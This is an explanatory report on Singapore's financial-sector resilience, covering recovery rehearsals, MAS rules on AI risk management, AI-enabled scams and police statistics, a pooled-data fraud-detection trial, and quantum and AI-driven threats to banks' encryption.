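A rehearsal of the recovery plan should start with the live network switched off, because staff often discover only then that the recovery instructions, passwords and encryption keys are stored on the systems they are trying to recover. They may also lose their usual means of talking to one another, so the bank needs a way to coordinate its response that does not depend on its own network. The rehearsal is complete when the restored accounts match an independent record and test payments go through, which is much stronger evidence of recovery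 than a message that the backup copied successfully.

Staff should also practise saving evidence. MAS's proposals would require procedures for collecting and preserving it, but a team in a hurry may wipe the infected machines and erase the record of how the attacker got in. Without that record, the institution may not find the weakness, and the attacker could use it again.

### Keeping payments going in the meantime

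Since August 2025, an arrangement called stand-in processing has let customers keep making contactless NETS payments during a bank disruption. Normally the payment network sends each payment request to the customer's bank, which checks the account before approving it. When the bank can't respond, a stand-in system approves small payments under rules agreed beforehand, and the bank settles them once it recovers.

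A stand-in system doesn't have up-to-date balances, so some customers will spend money they don't have. The limit caps the bank's loss from each of them. If the limit were S$100 a customer and 300,000 customers paid this way during an outage, they could spend at most S$30 million. The bank would recover nearly all of it, because most of them would have had the money.

MAS wants major banks to build something similar for transfers between accounts. These are a harder case because they can be far larger than a shop purchase, and a criminal can move the money onward within minutes. A stand-in system may also lack the bank's full fraud checks, which would give criminals a reason to knock out the main system. A sensible version might allow small transfers to people the customer has paid before and hold the rest.

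The stand-in system also has to be independent of whatever failed. If it runs the same software as the main system, a single flaw or bad patch could stop both. A fallback that normally handles very little traffic may also suddenly have to carry all of a bank's. MAS's proposed rules on capacity would require institutions to make sure that critical systems, and the systems they depend on, could cope with such surges.

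### Depending on suppliers

Many of the systems that a bank must patch and restore belong to other companies. Banks rely on long chains of commercial and open-source software and outside suppliers, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, warns that the effects of a disruption or policy change at one provider, including a provider of frontier AI, can spread across institutions and countries.

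In March 2026 MAS consulted on updated guidelines for operational and third-party risk management. Chia said the new versions set higher expectations for how institutions understand and manage their arrangements with the outside companies they rely on. He gave no date for the final text.

For the threats Chia described, a bank most needs to know how soon a supplier will tell it about a flaw, how soon a patch will follow, and what the bank can do in the meantime. It should write these commitments into the contract, along with the right to involve the supplier in recovery rehearsals. It also needs to know who the supplier's own suppliers are. Otherwise, it might pay two companies so that one can replace the other, then find in an emergency that both run on the same cloud service.

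A small institution has little power to demand any of this from a global cloud company. It would have more if many institutions asked for the same terms, perhaps through ABS, or if MAS set minimum terms that suppliers had to meet to win business from any regulated firm.

AI suppliers create a newer form of dependence. If a bank relies on one company's model to sort its security alerts and check its code, and the company withdraws access or a foreign government orders it to, the bank would face the same number of flaws with much less help. It can prepare by running the work on a second model for a day and recording how much slower or less accurate the results are. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is a useful second model, even if somewhat weaker, because nobody can switch it off remotely.

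The Financial Stability Institute paper finds that financial authorities are mostly strengthening their existing rules on cyber risk and resilience instead of writing separate ones for AI-enabled attacks. Singapore's proposals fit this pattern well. Almost everything in the technology-risk consultation would have been good advice ten years ago. The case for making it compulsory now is that institutions will have to do these things more often and with less time for each.

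### When the defence itself uses AI

MAS has told institutions to use AI to defend themselves, and its guidelines on AI risk management, issued on 7 October 2026, will apply to those tools. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports two phases: institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers capability and controls over an AI system's life cycle, from development to retirement.

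A bank might buy an AI tool that monitors its network and disconnects any account showing suspicious activity. In the first phase, the board and senior management would have to decide how much risk they will accept from such tools and who is accountable for them. The bank would also have to identify the tool as AI, record it, and assess how much it matters. MAS's draft proposed basing this assessment on the tool's possible impact, its complexity, and how heavily the institution relies on it. In the second phase, the bank would need suitable controls over testing the tool, changing it and monitoring it in use.

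A bank remains accountable for third-party AI in its services, CNA reported, so it can't simply blame the supplier if the tool wrongly locks out 10,000 customers. This is the most demanding part of the guidelines for a bank that buys its defences, because the supplier may keep its training data secret and may update the model without telling anyone.

The bank can still test what the tool does without access to the supplier's code. It could keep a set of 200 past attacks and 2,000 harmless events, and run the tool on them after every update. If the old version caught 190 of the attacks and the new one catches 170, staff can go back to the old version or check more alerts themselves. They should refresh the set regularly, because a tool can do well on old attacks and miss new ones. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the bank will need to run the tests on a fixed schedule instead.

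MAS urged institutions in April 2026 to adopt AI for security faster, and it has required AI-assisted red teaming at key institutions since July, but the life-cycle expectations don't apply until October 2028. Banks could therefore spend more than two years installing powerful defensive tools before MAS expects full controls over them. The binding technology-risk notices apply in the meantime, and a cautious bank would adopt the life-cycle controls early, starting with the tools that can change or shut down live systems.

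On 20 March 2026, MAS published the MindForge toolkit, which it developed with a group of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners in a project that began in mid-2023. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes a handbook whose four parts follow the structure of the proposed guidelines, with a collection of case studies from institutions' experience. MAS plans to update the handbook as practice and its own expectations change. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* reports that ABS published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking on 24 March.

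### What the industry objected to

MAS consulted on the AI guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), which has about 150 member firms, supported the general approach but sent 13 pages of comments. MAS later reported "strong support" among respondents for guidelines based on principles and proportionate to risk. The final guidelines met some of ASIFMA's requests better than others.

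| What ASIFMA asked for | What MAS decided |
| --- | --- |
| A longer or phased introduction | Two phases, ending in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Lighter treatment of low-risk internal tools | All forms of AI are covered, but institutions apply the guidelines in proportion to risk |
| A focus on AI that institutions buy directly, with suppliers accountable for what they control | Institutions are accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver |
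| More guidance on complex systems and AI agents | A further consultation on AI agents in 2027 |

The extra year may help most with suppliers. ASIFMA had asked for more time on AI inventories, life-cycle controls and third-party governance. The draft put the detailed third-party controls in its life-cycle section, so if MAS kept that structure, institutions have until October 2028 to meet them. The inventory requirement probably falls in the first phase.

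ASIFMA's strongest argument was that firms should not have to meet life-cycle obligations for AI that runs entirely within a supplier's environment and that they neither bought nor manage. Nearly every supplier will soon use some AI in its own work, and a bank can't assess a model that it did not choose and can't see. But a customer who loses money has a relationship with the bank, not the supplier. If the bank could pass on its responsibility, it would also have less reason to choose suppliers carefully. MAS was right to keep the bank accountable, though its supervisors will have to accept that the bank sometimes has only indirect evidence, such as a supplier's certification and the bank's own tests of the results.

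Under the draft, institutions were expected to carry out "compensatory testing" where a supplier disclosed too little. ASIFMA asked what counted as too little, a fair question because the leading AI companies disclose only part of how they build their models. It also worried about suppliers making frequent changes without notice, and wanted the duty to report updates to focus on general-purpose AI providers under direct contract, such as OpenAI. That would cover many defensive tools but miss a security product that adds AI to an existing feature without announcing it.

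ASIFMA gave anomaly detection, in which software looks for unusual activity, as an example of a low-impact internal tool. That classification is harder to accept when the tool is used for security. A tool that only flags odd expense claims is low-risk, but one that a bank relies on to spot intruders can do great harm if it fails unnoticed. ASIFMA's own principle, that risk depends on how an institution uses AI and how much it relies on it, would put the security tool in a higher category.

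ASIFMA also questioned the draft's reference to "kill switches" for turning AI off at once, because some systems aren't built to allow it. It suggested alternatives such as limiting how fast the AI can act, disabling only one function, or sending the work to a fallback. For a defensive tool, these may well be safer than a full shutdown. A bank that switches off its intrusion detection because of false alarms loses that protection until staff take over, and an attacker could set off the false alarms on purpose. If the bank instead removed only the tool's ability to disconnect accounts, false alarms would no longer cut off accounts, and the tool could still alert staff to attacks.

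## Stopping AI-enabled scams

In about four out of five reported scams in Singapore, victims make the payment themselves, without anyone breaking into their accounts. Patching and red teaming can't prevent these payments, so banks have to find ways to delay or question payments that look genuine. Better login methods mainly help with the remaining fifth.

### How AI changes a scam

Language models largely free scammers from having to choose between sending the same clumsy message to many people and spending days tailoring an approach to one. A model can take names, employers and recent purchases from social media or leaked data, write to each person in their own language, and answer the replies.

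Deepfakes can imitate a voice from a short recording or put someone else's face on a video call. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* describes a scam in which a supposed chief executive contacts an employee about a confidential merger. Some of these scammers used "digital manipulation techniques", including in Zoom meetings. They might also ask the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which discourages the employee from checking with colleagues. Bad spelling and an unfamiliar voice are no longer reliable warning signs. It still helps to hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs.

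Banks can spot a break-in more easily than a scam that persuades a customer to pay, because an intruder may use an unknown device or forge an instruction. The scammed customer logs in on their own phone and approves the transfer. The bank can't see that the reason for the payment is false, and if staff ask, the customer may repeat a story that the scammer supplied. Since July 2025 the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who refuse to believe they are being scammed, but they had issued only 18 such orders by the end of June 2026.

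### What the police figures show

Scam cases fell 27.6% in 2025 and losses fell 17.9%. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports further falls in the first half of 2026.

| | Full year 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam cases | 37,308 | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Losses | S$913.1 million | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million |
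| Median loss per case | S$1,644 | S$1,682 | S$1,350 |
| Cases in which victims made the transfer themselves | 81.8% | 78.8% | 80.8% |

The latest fall in losses may be smaller than the 17.9% these figures show. ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, but the police have since raised that figure by almost 10%. If they raise the 2026 figure by the same proportion, the fall will be about 10%.

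The police sort scams by type, platform and victim's age, but they do not appear to count those that used AI. Counting them would be hard because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. Some of the most common scams hardly need AI. E-commerce scams, including 605 that involved Pokémon trading cards, made up 23% of cases in the first half of 2026 but only 2% of losses.

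The evidence is mixed for the scams where AI should help criminals most. Fake friend calls, in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim knows, fell from 1,052 cases to 353, even though voice cloning should make them easier. Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million. But losses to business email compromise, which includes impersonating chief executives, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. That rise is weak evidence, because it comes from only 262 cases and losses of this type had fallen 60% in 2025.

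AI has therefore not caused a visible surge in scams in Singapore. Scams might still have fallen further without AI, because the authorities were also doing much more to block scammers. The police disrupted more than 52,200 malicious websites in the first half of 2026, up from about 30,200 a year earlier, and phone companies blocked over 70 million potential scam calls.

### What each control stops

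A one-time password is a short code that a bank sends, often by text message, to confirm a login or payment. A scammer with a fake bank website can ask for the code and enter it on the real site before it expires. Major retail banks no longer text codes for card payments to customers who have a digital token, a banking app feature that asks the customer to approve each request. With the token, there is no code to read out or type into a fake site.

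A scammer can still trick the customer into giving the approval. In one ongoing series of cases, victims received a message about an undelivered parcel, entered their card or bank details on a fake courier site, and approved the transaction in their banking app, thinking they were paying a small redelivery fee. An approval screen that clearly shows the true amount and recipient would give them a chance to notice the scam, if they read it.

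Major retail banks also use their apps to counter fake calls. The app now shows a notification when the bank phones a customer, so a customer who sees none has reason to hang up, even if the voice is convincing. The notification doesn't help with callers who claim to be from a phone company or the police.

Cooling periods delay risky steps, such as raising a transfer limit or changing contact details. They work best against scams that depend on panic, and against a thief who has got into an account and needs a higher limit to empty it. Since October 2025, major retail banks have also blocked or held transfers that would drain large sums from accounts with substantial balances. Delays are less useful against investment scams, because a victim who has watched fake profits grow for weeks is unlikely to change their mind after a day's wait. Investment scams cost victims S$169.8 million in the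 first half of 2026, more than any other type.

Money Lock lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. To release the money, the customer has to take a further step, such as visiting a branch or a cash machine, so a thief with full control of the customer's banking app can't move it. Chia said customers had locked about S$47 billion by May 2026, almost double the amount a year earlier. By the end of June, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 each.

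Those billions measure how widely customers use Money Lock, not how much theft it has prevented. Scammers took less than S$1 billion in 2025, so most of the locked money would have been safe anyway. A scammer can also persuade the victim to unlock the money. The police report that victims still deposit cash into scammers' accounts at cash machines, or hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which no setting in a banking app can prevent.

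Passkeys replace passwords with a pair of digital keys. The private key stays on the customer's device, and the website holds the matching public key. At login the device proves it has the private key, but only for the genuine web address, so a fake site gets nothing a scammer can use. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job, and a thief would need to physically have it.

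MAS is still studying both methods with banks so that the industry is ready when it needs them. Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity service, introduced passkeys on 1 July 2026, starting with iPhone users. It kept its older login methods, including text-message codes, so that nobody would lose access. A scammer can still try to steer a victim towards a weaker method. Even if every bank adopted passkeys and dropped all other login methods, a customer could still log in securely and send money to a scammer.

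### The trial on pooled data

To catch those payments, a bank has to recognise something suspicious in the transfer itself, but it often has too little information to do so. Suppose customers of four banks each send S$2,000 to a scammer's account at a fifth bank within an hour. Each sending bank sees one ordinary-looking payment. The receiving bank sees all four but knows little about the senders, and the scammer may move the money on within minutes.

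MAS's trial with five banks is meant to fill these gaps by pooling the banks' data with data from public agencies. MAS announced the trial on 4 May 2026 in a release that Mondo Visione republished as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The participants train and test models on past transaction data, including account numbers, to identify higher-risk payments and accounts. MAS provides a secure environment, limits access to authorised staff, and will delete all the data when the trial ends.

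The banks hash the account numbers, converting each one into a string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. If every bank's method gives the same string for the same account, a model can follow money between banks without identifying the account holders. Simple hashing would be weak protection, because a computer could try all ten billion possible ten-digit account numbers. MAS said that only the bank that contributed an account number could identify it, so the banks presumably add a secret to the calculation. MAS does not appear to have published the method, the names of the banks, or how much improvement would count as success.

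Past data also has limits. Some victims never report a scam, so their payments stay labelled as legitimate and a model may learn to ignore similar ones. Scammers will change their behaviour once banks start using a new model. A live test would show how well the model detects scams after they do, but MAS has described only tests on historical transactions.

A simpler police trial suggests that sharing data helps. The police gave selected banks the numbers and holders' details of accounts linked to scams. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. The government has proposed a law to support wider sharing of this kind among the police, banks, phone companies and online services.

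Chia said the findings of the pooled-data trial, due in 2027, would help banks improve their own fraud models and inform the decision on whether to set up an industry-level utility, a shared service that would pool data and run AI models on it.

The government now seems closer to building an industry-wide AI system to detect scams. On 18 November 2026, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, announced a national AI mission on financial crime. MAS will begin a design study in early 2027 to produce a blueprint, including how the system would run and who would govern it, according to *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026). *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) described such a system as the aim. MAS may therefore start designing the system before it knows whether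 pooled data works well enough to justify building it. That saves time if the results are good, but MAS should be willing to stop if they aren't.

The mission will also help developers who have no access to bank records. Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026) reported that MAS and the new Future of Finance Institute will give these developers synthetic data, initially for work on financial crime. Synthetic records are invented to imitate real ones and expose far less about customers, but a model that performs well on invented scams must still be tested on real ones.

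### Why most alerts are false

Scams are hard to detect partly because they are rare among ordinary payments. Suppose 50 of 1,000,000 transfers are scams, and a model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate transfers. It would catch 45 scams and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

The bank could reduce false alarms by setting the model to flag only the most suspicious transfers, but it would then miss more scams. Better data could reduce false alarms without this drawback. For instance, a large payment to a new recipient may look suspicious to the sender's bank, while data from other banks shows that the recipient is a builder with years of ordinary customers. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much false alarms matter.

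| Model | Scams caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bank's data | 45 of 50 | 1,000 | 4% |
| One bank's data, flagging fewer transfers | 30 of 50 | 200 | 13% |
| Pooled data, used to catch more scams | 49 of 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Pooled data, used to cut false alarms | 45 of 50 | 200 | 18% |

If staff spend ten minutes on each alert, the first model creates about 174 hours of work and the last about 41. The bank also delays fewer legitimate payments for every scam it catches, between four and five with the last model compared with 22 with the first. Fewer false alarms would make customers more likely to take a warning seriously.

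Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the payment. Scams cost victims an average of about S$24,500 each in 2025. If the first model catches 45 scams of that size and half the victims change their minds during the delay, the bank saves them about S$550,000, or S$550 for each legitimate customer whose payment it delays. At the median loss of S$1,644, the saving is only S$37 per delayed customer. A bank could reasonably hold a suspicious transfer of S$50,000 for several hours but only show a warning for one of S$500. It also needs a quick way to release urgent payments, since delaying a house deposit or hospital payment can cause real harm.

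The risk to privacy is harder to quantify. Even without names, payment records can reveal a person's rent, medical treatment and debts, and someone who knows the date and exact amount of one payment might be able to identify that person's other payments. The trial limits this risk by deleting its data. A permanent utility would continually need new transaction data from most of the population, and would be an attractive target for the AI-assisted hackers MAS is worried about.

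A shared system could also spread mistakes. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can still use an account elsewhere, but a false flag in a shared system might block them at every bank. MAS's blueprint should specify who can correct a flag, how quickly, and which institution is responsible for the harm. The AI risk-management guidelines already make each bank accountable for third-party AI in its services, but a customer may not know which bank's data caused the problem.

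MAS could make the choice easier by comparing the pooled model with both each bank's own model and the police's simpler method of sharing a list of suspect accounts. If the list catches nearly as many scams, there is little reason to collect everyone's transactions. The case for a utility is much stronger if the pooled model catches many more scams or raises far fewer false alarms.

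## When a quantum computer could break banks' encryption

No quantum computer can yet break the encryption that banks use. The largest machines have hundreds of times fewer qubits, their basic components, than the best-understood attack designs require. Chia reported in July that a machine capable of breaking it was estimated to be 5 to 10 years away, with some views below 5. That estimate is reasonable for planning but depends on engineering that nobody has demonstrated. In December 2026, it became public that AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of today's cryptography, which attackers may be able to exploit without a quantum computer.

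### What banks use cryptography for

When a customer pays a bill through a banking app, cryptography hides the details from anyone watching the network and lets the app verify that it has reached the real bank. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows who authorised the payment and that nobody has since changed the amount.

Shared-key encryption uses one secret key to lock and unlock data. It is fast, and banks use it for nearly all bulk data, usually with a method called AES. But both sides need the same key, and they can't send it openly over the internet.

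In public-key cryptography, a bank has a pair of keys, one that it publishes and one that it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the bank or check the bank's signature, but only the secret key can decrypt the message or create the signature. A banking app typically uses public-key methods for a fraction of a second to check the bank's identity and agree on a new shared key, then uses AES for everything after that. An attacker who breaks the first step gets the shared key and doesn't need to break AES.

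The two main families of public-key methods rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the secret key. The common version, RSA-2048, uses a 2,048-bit product, which is about 617 digits long. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is the result of adding a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker has to work out how many. Its keys are much shorter, typically 256 bits. Software updates, web connections, passwordless logins and administrators' access to cloud systems all use elliptic curves, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 paper by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google and elsewhere.

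### How a quantum computer would find the key

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern.

One can pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7, raise it to successive powers, and note the remainder when each power is divided by 15.

| Power of 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
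| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² is 49, which lies between 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, which gives 15 = 3 × 5. The method works because 48 × 50, which equals 7⁴ − 1, is a multiple of 15, but neither 48 nor 50 is. If the period is odd, or if one of the two numbers is a multiple of 15, the attacker starts again with a number other than 7.

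For RSA-2048 the period can be hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer can put its qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, into a combination of a vast number of powers and calculate with all of them in one run. Reading the result then would reveal only one random remainder. Shor's algorithm therefore makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that answers unrelated to the period mostly cancel out and those related to it reinforce each other. Ordinary arithmetic then recovers the period. A similar search for a repeating pattern reveals the secret number behind an elliptic-curve key.

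AES has no such pattern to find. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up guessing the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find the right one. These steps have to run one after another, so even at an optimistic million steps a second, they would take about 585,000 years. Using 10,000 machines would make the search only 100 times faster. A bank that is still worried can switch to 256-bit keys, which raise the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸.

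### Reading old secrets and forging new signatures

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said in a 2 December release that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency gave no examples in the release, and a bank cannot tell whether anyone has copied its traffic. *The quantum threat has a deadline. What should businesses protect first?* (Siak, 2026) lists financial records among the data at risk because they must stay confidential for years.

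Nobody can forge a digital signature this way until a quantum computer capable of it exists, so a bank that replaces its signature methods the day before has lost nothing. If the bank is late, an attacker can impersonate it, its customers or its software suppliers.

| Bank data or system | Main danger | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer records and transactions sent over a network | Reading later | The bank can't recall a copy that somebody has already made |
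| Backups sent to a cloud provider | Reading later | The data may stay sensitive for decades |
| One-time passwords | Very little | They expire within minutes |
| Customer logins with passkeys | Forgery | An attacker could log in as the customer |
| Payment instructions between institutions | Forgery | A false instruction would carry a valid signature |
| Software updates | Forgery | Malicious code would appear to come from the supplier |
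| Long-term contracts with digital signatures | Forgery | The signature would no longer prove who signed |
| Stored data under a 256-bit AES key | Very little | The exception is a key that the bank itself protected with RSA or elliptic curves |

Early machines would probably be too slow to decrypt every recorded connection. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking one 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take 18 to 23 minutes. Modern web connections use a fresh key each time, so at that speed one machine could open roughly 23,000 to 29,000 recorded connections a year. An attacker would choose the most useful ones, such as a link between two banks rather than one customer checking a balance. Some older connections are more exposed because they shared an RSA key, and breaking that key would open every connection that used it.

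A forged signature can do more damage than a decrypted connection, particularly if the signature belongs to a company whose updates run on thousands of machines. Banks have other defences against false payments, including limits, fraud checks and the ability to reverse some transactions. Babbush and colleagues point out that cryptocurrencies mostly lack these, so one forged signature can move money permanently. They estimate that a fast quantum computer, with preparation, could find a Bitcoin user's private key in about nine minutes, less than the ten minutes the network takes on average to record a payment. Dealers in digital payment tokens could therefore be among the first Singapore institutions to suffer losses.

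### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits make errors far more often than ordinary bits. The main estimates assume one error in every thousand operations, but an attack needs tens of millions to billions of operations in a row. Engineers therefore plan to use most of the machine to detect and correct errors, by combining hundreds of physical qubits into each logical qubit.

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. With the same assumptions about hardware, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that it would take under a million qubits and less than a week. The new design needs about 1,400 logical qubits. It stores most of them in a compact form that uses 430 physical qubits each, while those in active use need 1,352 each. With space for the calculations, the total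 is 897,864 physical qubits. Each run takes about 12 hours, and the attacker needs about nine runs.

Elliptic curves are an easier target because their keys are shorter. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, including Gidney, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough to break a 256-bit curve. They kept the details of the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they had the key part of the design without revealing it. But in June other researchers openly published a design that needs similar computing resources for the main step, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

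Gidney saw no way to reduce the RSA figure another tenfold without changing the hardware assumptions, as the lower estimates of 2026 do. A design called Pinnacle would factor RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but each qubit would need links to ten others, some far away on the chip, instead of four neighbours. Babbush and colleagues add that the factoring would take nearly a month and that nobody yet has an efficient way to process the design's error signals. They consider a simpler machine with half a million qubits better understood and probably more feasible.

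The lowest figure, 23,000 cat qubits to break RSA-2048, comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026), which appeared in October. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits in which one of the two main types of error is very rare. The figure assumes that this error never happens, which in practice means about once a century per qubit. If it happened about once an hour per qubit, the attack would need 45,000 cat qubits.

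| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, four neighbours each |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | The same |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten links each, some long-distance |
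| Londe, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with one type of error absent |
| Londe, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | The same |

### Testing the 5-to-10-year estimate

Quantum computers in 2026 are much smaller than such an attack would require. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, lists IBM's Condor with 1,121 physical qubits and a machine from Atom Computing with 1,180. The best demonstrations of logical qubits range from the tens to about a hundred, while breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take 1,200 or more. A review from November similarly puts current devices at between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits.

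For Chia's figures to be right, the number of physical qubits in a quantum computer, starting from 1,200, would have to double at these intervals.

| Qubits needed | Ready in 3 years | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 19 months |
| 500,000 | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 14 months |
| 1 million | Every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |

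Ten years looks achievable if progress is steady. Five years requires very rapid growth, and anything much shorter probably requires one of the more exotic designs to work. These records have stood since 2023, when IBM and Atom Computing announced their machines, but developers have since concentrated more on reducing errors than on adding qubits. The table also doesn't account for the quality of the qubits, and even a million would be useless for breaking encryption if their error rate were too high.

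Sceptics can point out that the largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). Almost all the reduction in the estimates has come from better algorithms that nobody has run at anything near full size. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, objects that Gidney's figure assumes a chip with no defective qubits. Real chips have some, and working around them takes extra qubits. The estimates also depend heavily on other assumptions. In 2022 one team estimated that breaking an elliptic curve within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits.

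These are good reasons to doubt the shortest timelines, but the factoring record is a poor warning system. A quantum computer can barely run Shor's algorithm without error correction, and progress could be sudden once error correction works on a large scale. By Gidney's figures, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes 742 logical qubits, more than half of the 1,399 needed for RSA-2048. A bank that waits for a public demonstration on a smaller key might therefore get very little notice. A government that built such a machine might also keep it secret.

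Chia did not name the experts or say how likely they thought each date was, so the range can't be read as a probability. Twelve days before the speech, CSA's *Quantum-Safe Migration Handbook and Quantum Readiness Index* (2026) called the timeline uncertain. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports phasing out vulnerable methods after that date because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress. His reasoning supports MAS's end-of-decade target better than any particular forecast does.

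### Why the date alone can mislead

A bank doesn't necessarily have until the machine arrives. Cryptographers use a simple rule, usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca, that compares three periods:

*years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until the machine exists*

Some data will be readable while it still matters if the years it must stay secret plus the years migration takes exceed the years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 4, and the machine is 7 years away. The first two add up to 14 years, 7 more than the third. If the bank starts in 2026, it will keep sending data with the old methods until 2030. The last of that data must stay secret until 2040, but an attacker who recorded it could read it from 2033.

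The result depends heavily on the type of data. The next table shows how long the last data sent under the old methods would be exposed, again assuming the migration ends in 2030.

| Secrecy needed | Machine in 2031 | Machine in 2033 | Machine in 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (a login signature) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 years | 1 year | Safe | Safe |
| 10 years | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
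| 25 years | 24 years | 22 years | 19 years |

Login signatures are safe in all three cases because they only have to resist forgery until the bank replaces them. But if the quantum computer arrived in 2029, the bank would have to use forgeable signatures for a year.

For the 10-year records, even an instant migration in 2026 would come too late, because 10 + 0 is still more than 7. Anything an attacker copied in 2026 would become readable in 2033, though it would need to stay secret until 2036. The rule treats migration as a single event, but a real bank can limit further exposure by choosing what to move first. If it moved its most sensitive connections to quantum-resistant methods within one year instead of four, the last exposed records on those connections would date from 2027, not 2030.

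The rule also describes the worst case, in which somebody has recorded the data and thinks it worth decrypting. Most of a bank's traffic will never meet both conditions. A sensible ranking would combine how long the data must stay secret with its value to an attacker. Details of a planned merger may be very valuable but only for months, while a customer's identity documents and medical insurance records can be useful to a criminal or a foreign state for decades.

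### What AI has changed

All of these timelines assume that only a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves. In late 2026 that assumption became less secure.

On 2 December, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* disclosed that US AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies did not say which methods are affected and are withholding their techniques.

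Several specialists have tried to work out the rest, though none of their accounts has been officially confirmed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a quantum attack would not be a significant threat without big progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had not mentioned any. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the most common curves, was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

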